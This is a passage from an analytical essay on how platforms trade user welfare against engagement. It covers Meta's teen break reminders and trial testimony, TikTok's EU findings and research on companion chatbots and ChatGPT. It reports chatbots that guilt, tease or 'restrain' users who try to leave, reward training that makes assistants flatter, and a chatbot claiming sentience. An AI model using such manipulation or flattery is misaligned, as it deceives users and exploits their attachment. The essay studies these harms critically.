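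The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default* reports lower numbers from George Volichenko, a data scientist who worked on Instagram's mental wellbeing team in 2022 and early 2023. He told the jury that about two in every 1,000 weekly teenage users took up Instagram's tools against excessive use. His team had also found that fewer than 0.165% of teenage users switched on Take a Break and then took the break.

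| Figure | What it seems to count |
|---|---|
| Over 90% | Teenagers who kept the reminder on, out of those who had turned it on |
| 1.8% | Teenagers who used the feature, out of all teenagers on Instagram |
| 0.2% (two in 1,000) | Teenagers who took up the excessive-use tools, out of weekly teenage users |
| Under 0.165% | Teenagers who turned the reminder on and then took the break, out of all teenage users |

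The 1.8% is probably the share of all eligible users who had the feature switched on, while the lowest figure counts only those who acted on the reminder. If so, out of every 10,000 teenagers, 180 had the reminder on and about 16 of them, or one in 11, took a break. This is an inference, because the news reports from the trial don't define the 1.8% exactly. The figures may also come from different months, and "took up" in the two-in-1,000 figure could mean either switching a tool on or using it. On any of these readings, at least 98% of teenagers did without the feature, and the 90% described a very small group.

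Meta's lawyer, Brian Stekloff, said that two in 1,000 is still hundreds of thousands of teenagers, and Volichenko agreed. That is true if Instagram has at least 100 million teenage users a week. A tool that helps 200,000 teenagers is worth building, but it can't do much to reduce overuse across the platform. If 0.165% of teenagers each took one ten-minute break a week, the average teenager's use would fall by one second a week.

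### The default that Meta turned down

Volichenko's team had argued for turning the reminder on by default for younger teenagers, since people are much more likely to use a feature that is already on. The company refused. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," Volichenko testified, according to *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature* (Ortutay, 2026). He described a widespread fear that a default safety feature would cause large declines in those metrics, which several levels of leadership would then have to explain to their superiors.

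Internal documents from 2023 support this account. MLex (2026) quotes one in which staff wrote that their strategy relied on opt-in tools and low friction because of constraints meant to minimise "harm to the ecosystem". They called the strategy ineffective at reducing problematic use and at creating "a strong drumbeat externally". According to another document, the company strictly limited which users saw notices about the tools and how often, and only 33% of teenagers had heard of Take a Break. Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, acknowledged that Instagram knew fewer people would use the reminder if it wasn't the default.

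This is among the clearest conflict cases in the public record. A team believed a change would help young users, but the firm expected it to reduce use and rejected it. If the default would have cost Instagram $2 in lifetime value per teenager and been worth $5 to each teenager, the refusal implies that Meta's welfare weight was below 0.4. But nobody has published the real numbers, and the benefit may have been much smaller than the team hoped. Stekloff got Volichenko to agree that the reminder would never appear to someone who opens Instagram many times a day for short visits, even if that person had a serious problem. TikTok's prompt was on by default and cut use by only 1.4%. If Instagram's decision-makers expected their default to help teenagers as little, even a firm with a fairly high welfare weight might have refused it.

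Their fear of large declines doesn't fit well with that defence, though. A reminder that people ignore won't reduce core metrics much, so a firm that expects a big loss must expect the reminder to change behaviour. It could still believe the change wouldn't help teenagers, for example because it would interrupt conversations they valued.

Mosseri offered a different explanation. "Most teens didn't want it," he testified, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). "We decided to push forward with it anyway." But the two thirds of teenagers who had never heard of the reminder can't have decided against it. If the 33% and the 1.8% describe the same period, about 5% of those who knew of the reminder used it. That is a small share, so Mosseri may be right about many of them, but others may just never have got round to changing the setting.

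Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, blamed the low adoption on the feature's design. He told the jury that Take a Break was "designed to fail", and compared it to an airbag that the driver has to turn on at the start of each journey, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies*. He also objected that users could dismiss the reminder with a tap. "Designed to fail" implies that Meta wanted the feature to fail, which is more than the evidence shows. The documents show that Meta limited the losses the feature could cause, and accepted that few people would use it as a result.

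Volichenko himself was more cautious. When Stekloff asked whether Meta's communication about the tool had been a sham, he said that it was accurate and that the team had reached its goal, but added, "I just did not think it was an ambitious enough goal." He testified under subpoena and without pay, and the rest of his evidence is more credible because this answer helped the other side.

### Who knew, and what the team was for

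Volichenko said that when he raised the low adoption figures, a manager told him not to worry about them and said the wellbeing team "exists partially to protect the company against the upcoming lawsuits" (Daily Journal, *Ex-Meta scientist says wellbeing team partly aimed to shield company from lawsuits*, 2026). One manager's remark doesn't settle why Meta paid for the team, and "partially" implies that the team may have had other purposes. But if avoiding liability was one of its purposes, Meta had a commercial reason to ship a feature that looked protective even if hardly anyone used it, so the launch of Take a Break is weaker evidence of concern for users.

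The trial also raised the question of what Instagram's leaders knew when they made decisions. In July 2023, Fogu's team was preparing a presentation for Mosseri about risks to teenagers. Company lawyers edited it heavily, and one employee wrote in a chat that the team apparently had to "limit their exposure to this information", referring to Mosseri and another senior executive. The lawyers removed material including a finding that teenagers saw bullying, suicide, hate and nudity 1.5 times as often as adults did. Fogu testified that the team put the material cut from the start of the presentation into a later part. Mosseri denied ever encouraging people to bring him less information, and said legal review was meant to ensure that the information he received was correct.

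This matters for the welfare weight because the calculation uses what the firm expected when it decided. An executive who never sees the harm figures may reject a protection in good faith, and the decision alone would then be weak evidence of how much that executive cares. But the firm as a whole had the figures. If it arranged for its decision-makers not to see them, it chose to decide without an estimate of what was at stake for users. An auditor should count such an arrangement against the firm, though Fogu's testimony makes it doubtful that the decision-makers here lacked the figures.

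### From opt-in to court order

In September 2024, nearly three years after launch, Instagram made Take a Break the default for teenagers as part of Teen Accounts. Users under 16 need a parent's consent to turn off its protections. Mosseri told the court that this made the argument about low early uptake "entirely moot". He said the reminders had "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped" and that he wished Instagram had fixed the feature sooner. But he objected to judging the company by one tool among many.

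Jason Slothouber, the lawyer for Colorado, pointed out that the default arrived only after the states had sued Meta in October 2023. But Fogu testified that the 2023 presentation to Mosseri had led to Teen Accounts, and that the team was already working on it in July, three months before the lawsuit. Meta's lawyers also produced a 2023 email in which the wellbeing team wrote of looking beyond "near-term regulatory requirements". The states' investigation was well advanced by July, however, so Meta could foresee a lawsuit.

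The dates therefore fit equally well with Meta caring more about users or responding to new incentives, since a large enough legal threat would lead even a firm with a welfare weight of zero to ship a default it had previously refused. An internal document shown at the trial suggests that somebody at Meta weighed compliance against legal penalties: "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." The document names Fogu as its lead author, but he did not remember writing it.

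Meta said in 2025 that 97% of teenagers aged 13 to 15 keep the default restrictions on. This is far higher than 1.8%, but most people leave settings as they find them, which weakens both figures as evidence of what teenagers want. A 14-year-old who would have to ask a parent to turn the reminder off may keep it without wanting it, and a 14-year-old in 2022 may have gone without it because they didn't know it existed. The 97% also covers the restrictions as a whole, not break reminders specifically. It shows that the protection now reaches almost everyone it was meant for, but not whether they take the breaks or feel better for it.

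Meta settled on 26 August 2026, eight days after the trial opened and before any verdict, as the California Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The judge pressed the lawyers on the details and approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Meta will pay up to about $17 billion over ten years and admits no liability. No court has therefore ruled on whether Meta deceived the public about Take a Break, and the testimony remains disputed evidence.

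The settlement replaces optional reminders with much stronger measures. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) sets out the terms. By late December 2026, Meta must interrupt teenagers after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day and show them a notice after any 15 minutes of continuous use. By late February 2027, it must limit under-18s to two hours a day across its apps and block their access between midnight and 6am. Only a parent can loosen the limit or the block.

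A court order requires these protections, so they aren't evidence of how much weight Meta gives to users' welfare. They should produce better evidence about effects, because Meta has to give an independent auditor data on how the interruptions perform among teenagers who average more than 60 and more than 90 minutes a day. The auditor will need to look beyond the time that counts towards the limit, which excludes messaging and videos of 22 minutes or longer. A teenager could reduce the counted time to two hours and still spend as long on the phone as before.

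The settlement also bears on one excuse for Meta's earlier caution, which is that a firm that limits teenagers' use by itself may lose them to a rival without limits. The firm would then give up money, and the teenagers would get no more sleep. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said the framework's success "depends on all other social media platforms following Meta's lead" (Michigan Public, 2026). If TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent terms, Meta's limit drops to one hour per app, with two hours in total, and the night block grows to nine hours. When Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues paid people to spend less time on Facebook in 2023, little of the time they saved went to Instagram or Snapchat. This weakens the excuse, but the experiment didn't test what happens when a whole generation of friends is restricted on one platform and free to use another.

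About 30% of the money also depends on Meta's rivals. According to PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, the states receive this part, about $5.3 billion, only if YouTube and TikTok meet conditions that include similar safety features. Meta has agreed to pay more if the outcome it is publicly asking for happens. It may think equal restrictions are worth the money, whether for teenagers' sake or because it would no longer be at a disadvantage. It may also think the outcome is unlikely.

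### Hidden like counts

Defaults made just as much difference to Project Daisy, Meta's plan to hide like counts. When users had to opt in, 0.72% hid the counts, compared with 35% who left them hidden when hiding was the default. Instagram chose the opt-in version in 2021, and Meta presented it in *Giving People More Control on Instagram and Facebook* (2021) as a way to let people "decide what works for them".

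The 35% who left the counts hidden are weaker evidence for Meta's critics than they first appear, because the other 65% switched the counts back on, so Meta was right that many people missed them. Whether hiding should have been the default depends on how many of the 35% benefited and how many simply never touched the setting. Suppose hidden counts are worth $1 to each person who benefits, and switching the counts back on is a nuisance worth 10 cents. If all of the 35% benefit, hiding by default produces an average gain of 35 cents per user and an average nuisance of 6.5 cents. If only a tenth of them benefit, the gain is 3.5 cents, and the default does more harm than good.

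The case for hiding like counts by default was stronger for teenagers. *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a Shorenstein Center working paper, found that hiding likes made them less important to teenagers and had positive effects on their wellbeing, with similar results on Facebook and Instagram. Meta could have hidden the counts by default only for teenagers on both platforms. It didn't, but Instagram said the effect on how people felt had been disappointing, and in 2021 the company might also have struggled to tell which users were teenagers.

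HackerNoon's *Facebook and Instagram's Utilization of Dopamine-Driven Features to Foster User Engagement*, a reprint of the states' complaint, quotes Mosseri as telling a conference in November 2019, during a discussion of like counts, that Instagram would make "decisions that hurt the business" if they were good for people's wellbeing and health. He was in effect claiming publicly that Instagram gives user welfare a positive weight. Project Daisy tested this claim. Hiding likes had reduced revenue by about 1%, and Instagram chose the version that almost nobody would use. That choice counts against the claim, but only to the extent that Instagram believed hiding likes improved wellbeing.

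In January 2026, the campaign group Fairplay was still asking Meta to revive the project, in its *Statement on Instagram ‘Friend’ Counts and Meta Pausing AI Characters for Teens* (2026). The settlement has now revived it for under-18s by requiring Meta to hide like counts from them by default, on their own posts and other people's. Only a parent can turn the counts back on.

### Testing the tools from outside

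Adoption figures and launch decisions don't show whether a protection works once it is on. For the September 2025 report *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, Béjar, academic researchers and campaign groups including Fairplay tested 47 of Instagram's safety features for teenagers. They judged that 30 were ineffective or no longer existed, nine worked with limitations, and eight worked as they should. Meta replied that the report misrepresented how its tools work, and that teenagers with the protections saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night.

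Meta and its critics could both be right, because a test account can show that a filter missed something it should have caught, while Meta's reply concerns what happens to millions of teenagers on average. A count of features also gives a minor filter the same importance as a block on messages from strangers. Béjar and Fairplay were already prominent critics of Meta, so they had a reason to judge its features strictly, just as Meta had a reason to judge them generously. The failures do not prove bad faith, because software often breaks when a company changes something else. A firm's response after someone has pointed out a broken protection would be clearer evidence of its motive, because the firm would then be choosing whether to fix it.

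The European Commission has gone further with TikTok because it could obtain internal data and documents. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (6 February 2026) concluded that TikTok's time-management tools don't seem to help users reduce and control their use, because they are easy to dismiss and "introduce limited friction". This agrees with the 1.4% in the Kentucky complaint, though the Commission's summary gives no figure. The Commission also found that parental controls may fail because parents need time and skill to set them up.

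The Commission also found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use in its risk assessment, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. A firm that wanted to know whether its limits protected anyone's sleep would naturally have checked these. TikTok may have been indifferent, or it may have considered them poor indicators, since a teenager can open an app often without being addicted to it. The Commission wants TikTok to change the app's basic design, for example by phasing out infinite scroll and introducing effective breaks, including at night.

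On 6 November, the European Commission issued separate preliminary findings about TikTok's main feed. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes how the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, officials analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They concluded that TikTok's own remedies do not work: its method of varying the feed is ineffective, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and tapping "not interested" stops working after a while.

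A user who taps "not interested" has stated a reflective preference about as plainly as an app allows. If the feed soon returns to the same subject, it is giving more weight to what the user watches than to what they asked for. That may be deliberate, but a system trained mainly on viewing time would do the same without anyone intending it. Officials said TikTok had identified some of these risks in its own assessments without analysing them properly, so it would be hard for the company to claim it didn't know about them.

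Neither set of findings is final. When the November findings came out, TikTok still had the right to examine and contest the evidence. It had called the February findings "categorically false". The Commission is keeping its detailed testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which also makes it harder for outsiders to judge how sound they are.

TikTok tested changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects in its feeds. According to Martin, who cites Bloomberg's reporting on an internal review, the company withheld these changes from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included Chase Nasca, who had seen a stream of videos about sadness and suicide before he died by suicide in February 2022, aged 16. The review can't show that the changes would have saved him.

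A control group is the usual way to find out whether a protection works, and TikTok could not have measured the effect properly without one. But a tenth of its users is a very large group. In the United States alone, where TikTok had 170 million users in 2024, it would be 17 million people. A test of average viewing habits needs far fewer. A test for rare and severe harm may need that many, but then the firm already suspects that the people in the group are in danger, and it has to decide when it has enough evidence to stop.

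## What do companion apps show?

People usually leave social media by closing the app, but users of a companion app sometimes tell the chatbot that they are going. A farewell shows a firm that wants to keep people talking when to try, and the chatbot's reply can make leaving easier or harder. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied these replies. It first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, and found farewells in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations across three collections. People were more likely to say goodbye after a longer exchange.

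### The farewell audit

The researchers tested six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. A language model, GPT-4o, played the user. After four exchanges with the chatbot, it sent a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", from a prepared list. The researchers recorded the reply and repeated the procedure 200 times on each app, using a new account or conversation each time.

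Two of the researchers then looked for six tactics in the 1,200 replies. A chatbot might complain that the user was leaving too soon, hint at something the user would miss, or suggest that it would suffer if abandoned. It might also press the user to answer a question, ignore the goodbye, or act out physical restraint, for example by grabbing the user's arm.

| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share |
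|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish lowers it to 31%. The two coders agreed on nearly every reply, but their definition of manipulation was broad. About a third of the manipulative replies were in the "leaving too soon" group, which includes lines a friend might use, such as "You're leaving already?" Without that group, the rate for the five apps drops to about 25%.

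Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as a duty to its shareholders. The audit found no manipulation of users by Flourish, which proves that a companion chatbot can let people leave. The researchers had predicted this result and credit the app's focus on wellbeing. But Flourish was also the only one of the six apps that sold no premium extras at the time, and it carried no adverts, so it had less to gain from longer conversations. We therefore can't tell from the audit whether its purpose or its incentives explain the result.

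The manipulative replies are also poor evidence of the company's intent. Character.AI hosts millions of user-created characters, and a chatbot playing a jealous lover may object to a goodbye even if nobody at the company wanted it to. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics come from training, from developers' instructions or from neither. An auditor can more easily judge a firm's decision to leave such replies in place after learning of them.

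### Which tactics would a selfish firm drop?

The researchers then ran three experiments with more than 3,300 American adults in all. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie and then said goodbye. Jessie replied with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative lines from the audit, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In the last experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

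| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intent to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint at something the user will miss | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Acting out physical restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complaint about leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Claim that the chatbot will suffer | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

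The widely quoted increase of up to 14 times refers to messages sent after the hint "before you go, I want to say one more thing". The increase is so large partly because most people sent nothing after a friendly farewell. The hint kept people for about 80 seconds longer.

People who received the hint stayed because they were curious. Anger explained some of the extra messages after each of the five lines, but not the extra time, which suggests that people wrote a quick rebuke and left. Enjoyment explained none of the increase. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative line. In three quarters of these, the person repeated that they were leaving. In the remaining experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15.

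Only three of the five lines made people significantly more likely to say they would stop using the app. The hint, which prolonged the conversation by far the most, did not, even though people rated it as more manipulative than an ordinary farewell. People were stating intentions about an imaginary app, and the experiment's ordinary farewell was a curt "Okay. That's all for now", which may also have put them off. Still, the results are a reason for auditors to treat the tactics separately.

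Suppose the app in the break-reminder example, with its $5.00 margin, 5% churn and $100 lifetime value, offers a companion funded by adverts. Pleading with users not to leave adds 5 cents to the monthly margin but raises churn to 5.5%, which reduces lifetime value to $91.82. Hinting at a secret adds 10 cents and doesn't change churn, which raises lifetime value to $102. A firm with a welfare weight of zero would drop the pleading and keep the hints. It could truthfully announce that its chatbot no longer begged people to stay, and users would probably be better off, but this wouldn't be evidence that the firm had sacrificed profit. Dropping the hints would cost the firm $2 per user. If each user would pay $5 to avoid the hints, a firm that knew this and dropped them anyway must have a welfare weight above 0.4.

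To tell which kind of firm it is dealing with, an auditor would need the firm's forecasts from before the change and, ideally, a long-term holdout group of users who still received the old replies. Outsiders can learn something from the chatbot's behaviour. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) applies inverse reinforcement learning to real conversations with companion chatbots. This method infers the reward that would best explain a system's behaviour. It could show that a chatbot acts as if it were rewarded for prolonging conversations, but not whether anyone at the firm intended this or what they expected to earn.

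### Training a companion to bring people back

Chai Research, which makes Chai, has published an unusually open account of training for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes a chatbot that drafts four replies to each message. A second, smaller model scores the drafts, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The company trains the scoring model on past conversations, so it can change the chatbot's behaviour by changing what the scoring model predicts.

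In a 30-day A/B test on new users, the company compared three scoring models with no scoring. The first predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, the second whether the user would accept the reply without pressing a button to get a different one, and the third whether both would happen.

| What the scoring model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
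|---|---|---|
| User continues talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These increases are relative, so if 10% of new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 24.7% increase raises that to about 12.5%. Avoiding replies that people disliked barely lengthened conversations, but it increased retention by twice as much as trying to keep people talking did. A companion app company could therefore stop optimising for conversation length, truthfully say so, and end up with more returning users.

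Microsoft saw a related pattern in its earlier chatbot, Zo. According to *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), users with the longest sessions returned for fewer sessions, although this correlation doesn't show that long sessions drove anyone away. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) says that retention may not match "the metrics that are of true interest", but the measure it adds is the average time spent per visiting user, which doesn't show how users fare.

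Slingshot AI has tried to include users' welfare in the training of its mental-health chatbot, Ash. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict 39 kinds of user behaviour, including gaining an insight, agreeing with the chatbot and returning within a set number of days. They then tested different combinations of these behaviours as rewards, with simulated users.

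Rewarding the chatbot only for getting users to agree with it produced 95% of the predicted retention gain of the 26-signal combination that Slingshot eventually used. However, simulated users wrote shorter messages and reported fewer insights. They also showed fewer signs of distress, but the researchers think this was because users disclosed less, not because they felt better. An auditor who saw only the retention and distress figures would therefore have approved a chatbot that flattered its users.

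The choice of reward was also a small conflict case. Combining all 39 signals gave a higher predicted retention gain than the 26-signal version (1.98 percentage points against 1.54), but it made users' messages shorter. Slingshot chose the 26-signal version after people had reviewed the simulated conversations. This is some evidence of a positive welfare weight, though it isn't strong, because the researchers trust their simulation to rank the options but not to measure the gaps between them. A mental-health company also has commercial reasons not to ship a chatbot that discourages people from talking about their problems.

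In a three-week live test with about 6,700 users in each group, the chosen version of the chatbot raised the share of users who returned after seven days by 2.6 percentage points. Users also expressed more positive feelings and more insights. Zhu and colleagues did not measure changes in depression symptoms, because too few people complete the surveys, so the test can't show whether users' mental health improved. They argue that people have to come back before the chatbot can help them. That is reasonable for a course of support, but it also means that the firm and a careful therapist would both want the return rate to rise.

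### Attachment without benefit

People may return to a companion because it helps them or because they have become attached to it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,028 British adults that separated the two. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". At high settings, the model joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user, while at low settings it was formal and distant. Each participant talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

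In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the distant ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points. People never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. Yet these versions made them an average of six points sadder when conversations ended, and raised their intention to seek AI companionship in future by nearly as much. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between "wanting" and "liking", a pattern researchers also see in addiction.

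The attachment brought no detectable benefit. After a month, the difference in emotional health between the warm and distant groups was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05. Social health, which covered loneliness and contact with other people, did not differ significantly either. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or politics. Those who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations, but this may be because the political conversations helped rather than because the personal ones did harm.

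About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a distant one, one more person showed this pattern, or one in every 11 when the warm version also discussed personal matters. This doesn't establish dependence, because the study measured wanting by how sad people felt when a conversation ended, and people can also feel sad saying goodbye to a good friend. Participants also talked to the chatbot on a fixed schedule, so the trial did not test whether attachment makes people return by choice.

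People became most attached to a moderately warm chatbot, because they found the warmest one off-putting. A firm that toned down an excessively affectionate companion could therefore make users more attached while presenting the change as a protection. The median model released in 2025 was already about halfway from neutral to the setting that produced the most attachment.

Not everyone who tries a companion chatbot keeps using it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who used a companion with people who played word games. After the study, 40 people kept playing the games for at least a few days, but only 14 kept using the chatbot. However, the study chose the task for both groups, and people who seek out a companion may respond differently. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a survey that followed 439 people over time, found that sustained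 companionship use predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because people had less contact with others. Participants weren't randomly assigned a companion, so the link may also arise because people who were already withdrawing from others turned to chatbots.

### Character.AI and its teenage users

Character.AI's most drastic protection was to bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It had already begun notifying users who spent an hour in a session, a measure it announced in December 2024. By then it was facing lawsuits from parents, including Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide. In Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) accused chatbot companies of deliberately designing their products to hook children by giving chatbots human-like mannerisms, constantly validating users and encouraging long conversations.

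Character.AI announced the ban on 29 October 2025 and promised to enforce it by 25 November, with daily time limits until then. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributed the decision to many lawsuits and growing pressure from lawmakers. Child-safety advocates praised the ban, though Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would verify ages.

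Character.AI's bankruptcy papers suggest that banning teenagers may have saved the company money. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures from the chief executive's court declaration, as reported by 404 Media. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month. If teenagers accounted for a tenth of both, losing them would have saved $1 million a month in computing and cost at most $530,000 a month in revenue.

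This estimate could be wrong in either direction. Some of the $10 million may have gone to developing models rather than running conversations, so losing teenagers would have saved less. The company had introduced adverts in mid-2025 and may have expected to earn more from each user in future. Investors and buyers may value a large audience even while it loses money. But as PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points out, computing costs rise with every conversation, so a protection that shortens conversations may have been cheap for this company or even profitable.

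Lawsuits gave Character.AI another commercial reason to act on teenage safety. In January 2026, Law360 reported that the company and Google had agreed to settle cases over harm to young users, including the suicides of two teenagers. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* quotes a joint statement that Character.AI then issued with the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represented plaintiffs. The statement praised the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on teenage safety. This praise carries less weight than an opponent's praise usually would, because it came with a settlement.

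Kentucky sued the company that same month. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that children could get around the ban by entering a false date of birth, and that a replacement feature called Stories still exposed them to violent and explicit romantic scenarios. If that is right, the ban protected fewer teenagers than the announcement implied, and the company also lost fewer of them. These are a plaintiff's allegations, but outsiders could check them fairly easily using accounts that pose as teenagers.

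Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its own explanation, in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), refers to "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, according to the filings, legal costs contributed but the business was unsustainable even without them. The bankruptcy is therefore weak evidence on whether protecting users, including teenagers, helps or hurts a company financially.

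The sale of the company may not show whether a new owner with different incentives would choose to keep the ban. Dozens of state attorneys general have told the bankruptcy court that any sale must address child safety and age checks, so a buyer may keep the ban only because it has to.

### Protections that the law requires

Legislators have begun to require some of these protections. New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, makes operators tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a default reminder every three hours for users the operator knows are minors. The reminder must tell them to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Both laws also require operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal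 thoughts.

Compliance is weak evidence of a firm's motives because penalties change what is profitable. SB 243 lets an injured user claim at least $1,000 per violation. If leaving out the reminder creates a 1% chance of such a claim, the expected cost is at least $10 per user, so even a firm that gave no weight to user welfare would include a reminder that reduced revenue by 50 cents per user.

An auditor can learn more from a firm that goes further than the law requires, for example by showing the reminder every 30 minutes or to adults in states that have no such law. Even then, the auditor has to rule out simpler explanations. One version for the whole country may be cheaper to maintain than several, and the firm may be preparing for rules it expects elsewhere. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reported that some companies had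 already begun changing their policies to prepare for possible investigations.

The three-hour interval also limits what the reminders can achieve. Someone who talks to a companion for 40 minutes at a time, five times a day, spends more than three hours with it but might never see a break reminder. In California, a company that had actually stopped minors from chatting would have to show the reminders to almost no one.

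### Does it help to know that a companion isn't human?

The reminders are most useful to people who have forgotten that they are talking to an AI, and most users probably haven't. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants knew they were talking to an AI and on average regarded it as more of a tool than a friend, but they still became attached. De Freitas and colleagues also told participants that Jessie was an AI, yet more than half of those who replied to its complaint that they were leaving too soon did so politely, as if to avoid hurting its feelings.

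Beliefs can change with longer use, however. After four weeks, people who had used the warmer chatbots were about 11 points more likely to say that AI seemed conscious and five points more likely to believe that it was. A single session did not change whether people believed AI was conscious. A reminder might slow this change, but it would probably do little good if the chatbot's next message contradicted it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations tended to continue for longer after a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, though the claims may not be the cause, since people who are already absorbed may prompt them.

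Reminders could also do harm. A person who confides in a chatbot because they have nobody else may feel lonelier when the app interrupts to say that they are not talking to a person. A result from Kirk and colleagues hints at how much tone matters. They let participants say goodbye to the chatbot at the end of the month, and 15.8% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% for the other versions.

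None of these experiments tested a reminder, so they can't show whether the laws help. A trial could test this by randomly giving companion users the standard notice, a kinder one that suggests contacting a friend, or no notice. It would need to follow them for months and record loneliness and contact with other people as well as time in the app. Time in the app isn't enough because a lonely user who closes the app after a reminder may be going to see a friend or may just feel rebuffed.

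## What do general assistants show?

People mostly use a general assistant to get something done, so its maker has more reason than a companion app's maker to treat return visits as a sign of usefulness. But in April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that had brought people back more often in tests, and withdrew it within days because it flattered them. The decision is unusually well documented, both in OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on The New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

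### The update that won its test

OpenAI refines ChatGPT by scoring its replies and training it to produce more like those that score well. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

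A small change in the weight given to user approval can make training favour flattery over honesty. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 out of 10 for quality and 6 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 7 and 9. If approval makes up 10% of the total, the honest reply wins by 7.8 to 7.2. If it makes up 30%, the flattering reply wins by 7.6 to 7.4. Training can therefore produce a model that flatters users even if nobody at the company wants it to.

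Engineers built many candidate versions and A/B tested the few that did best on intelligence and safety evaluations. A version called HH stood out. According to four employees, users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem that the people who tried the model seemed to like it. It listed "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, but didn't mention daily returns.

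Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and thought it felt off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team found it too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement. OpenAI gives a milder account, in which sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, although some testers felt something was slightly wrong. Both accounts could be accurate if the Slack discussion never reached the formal review.

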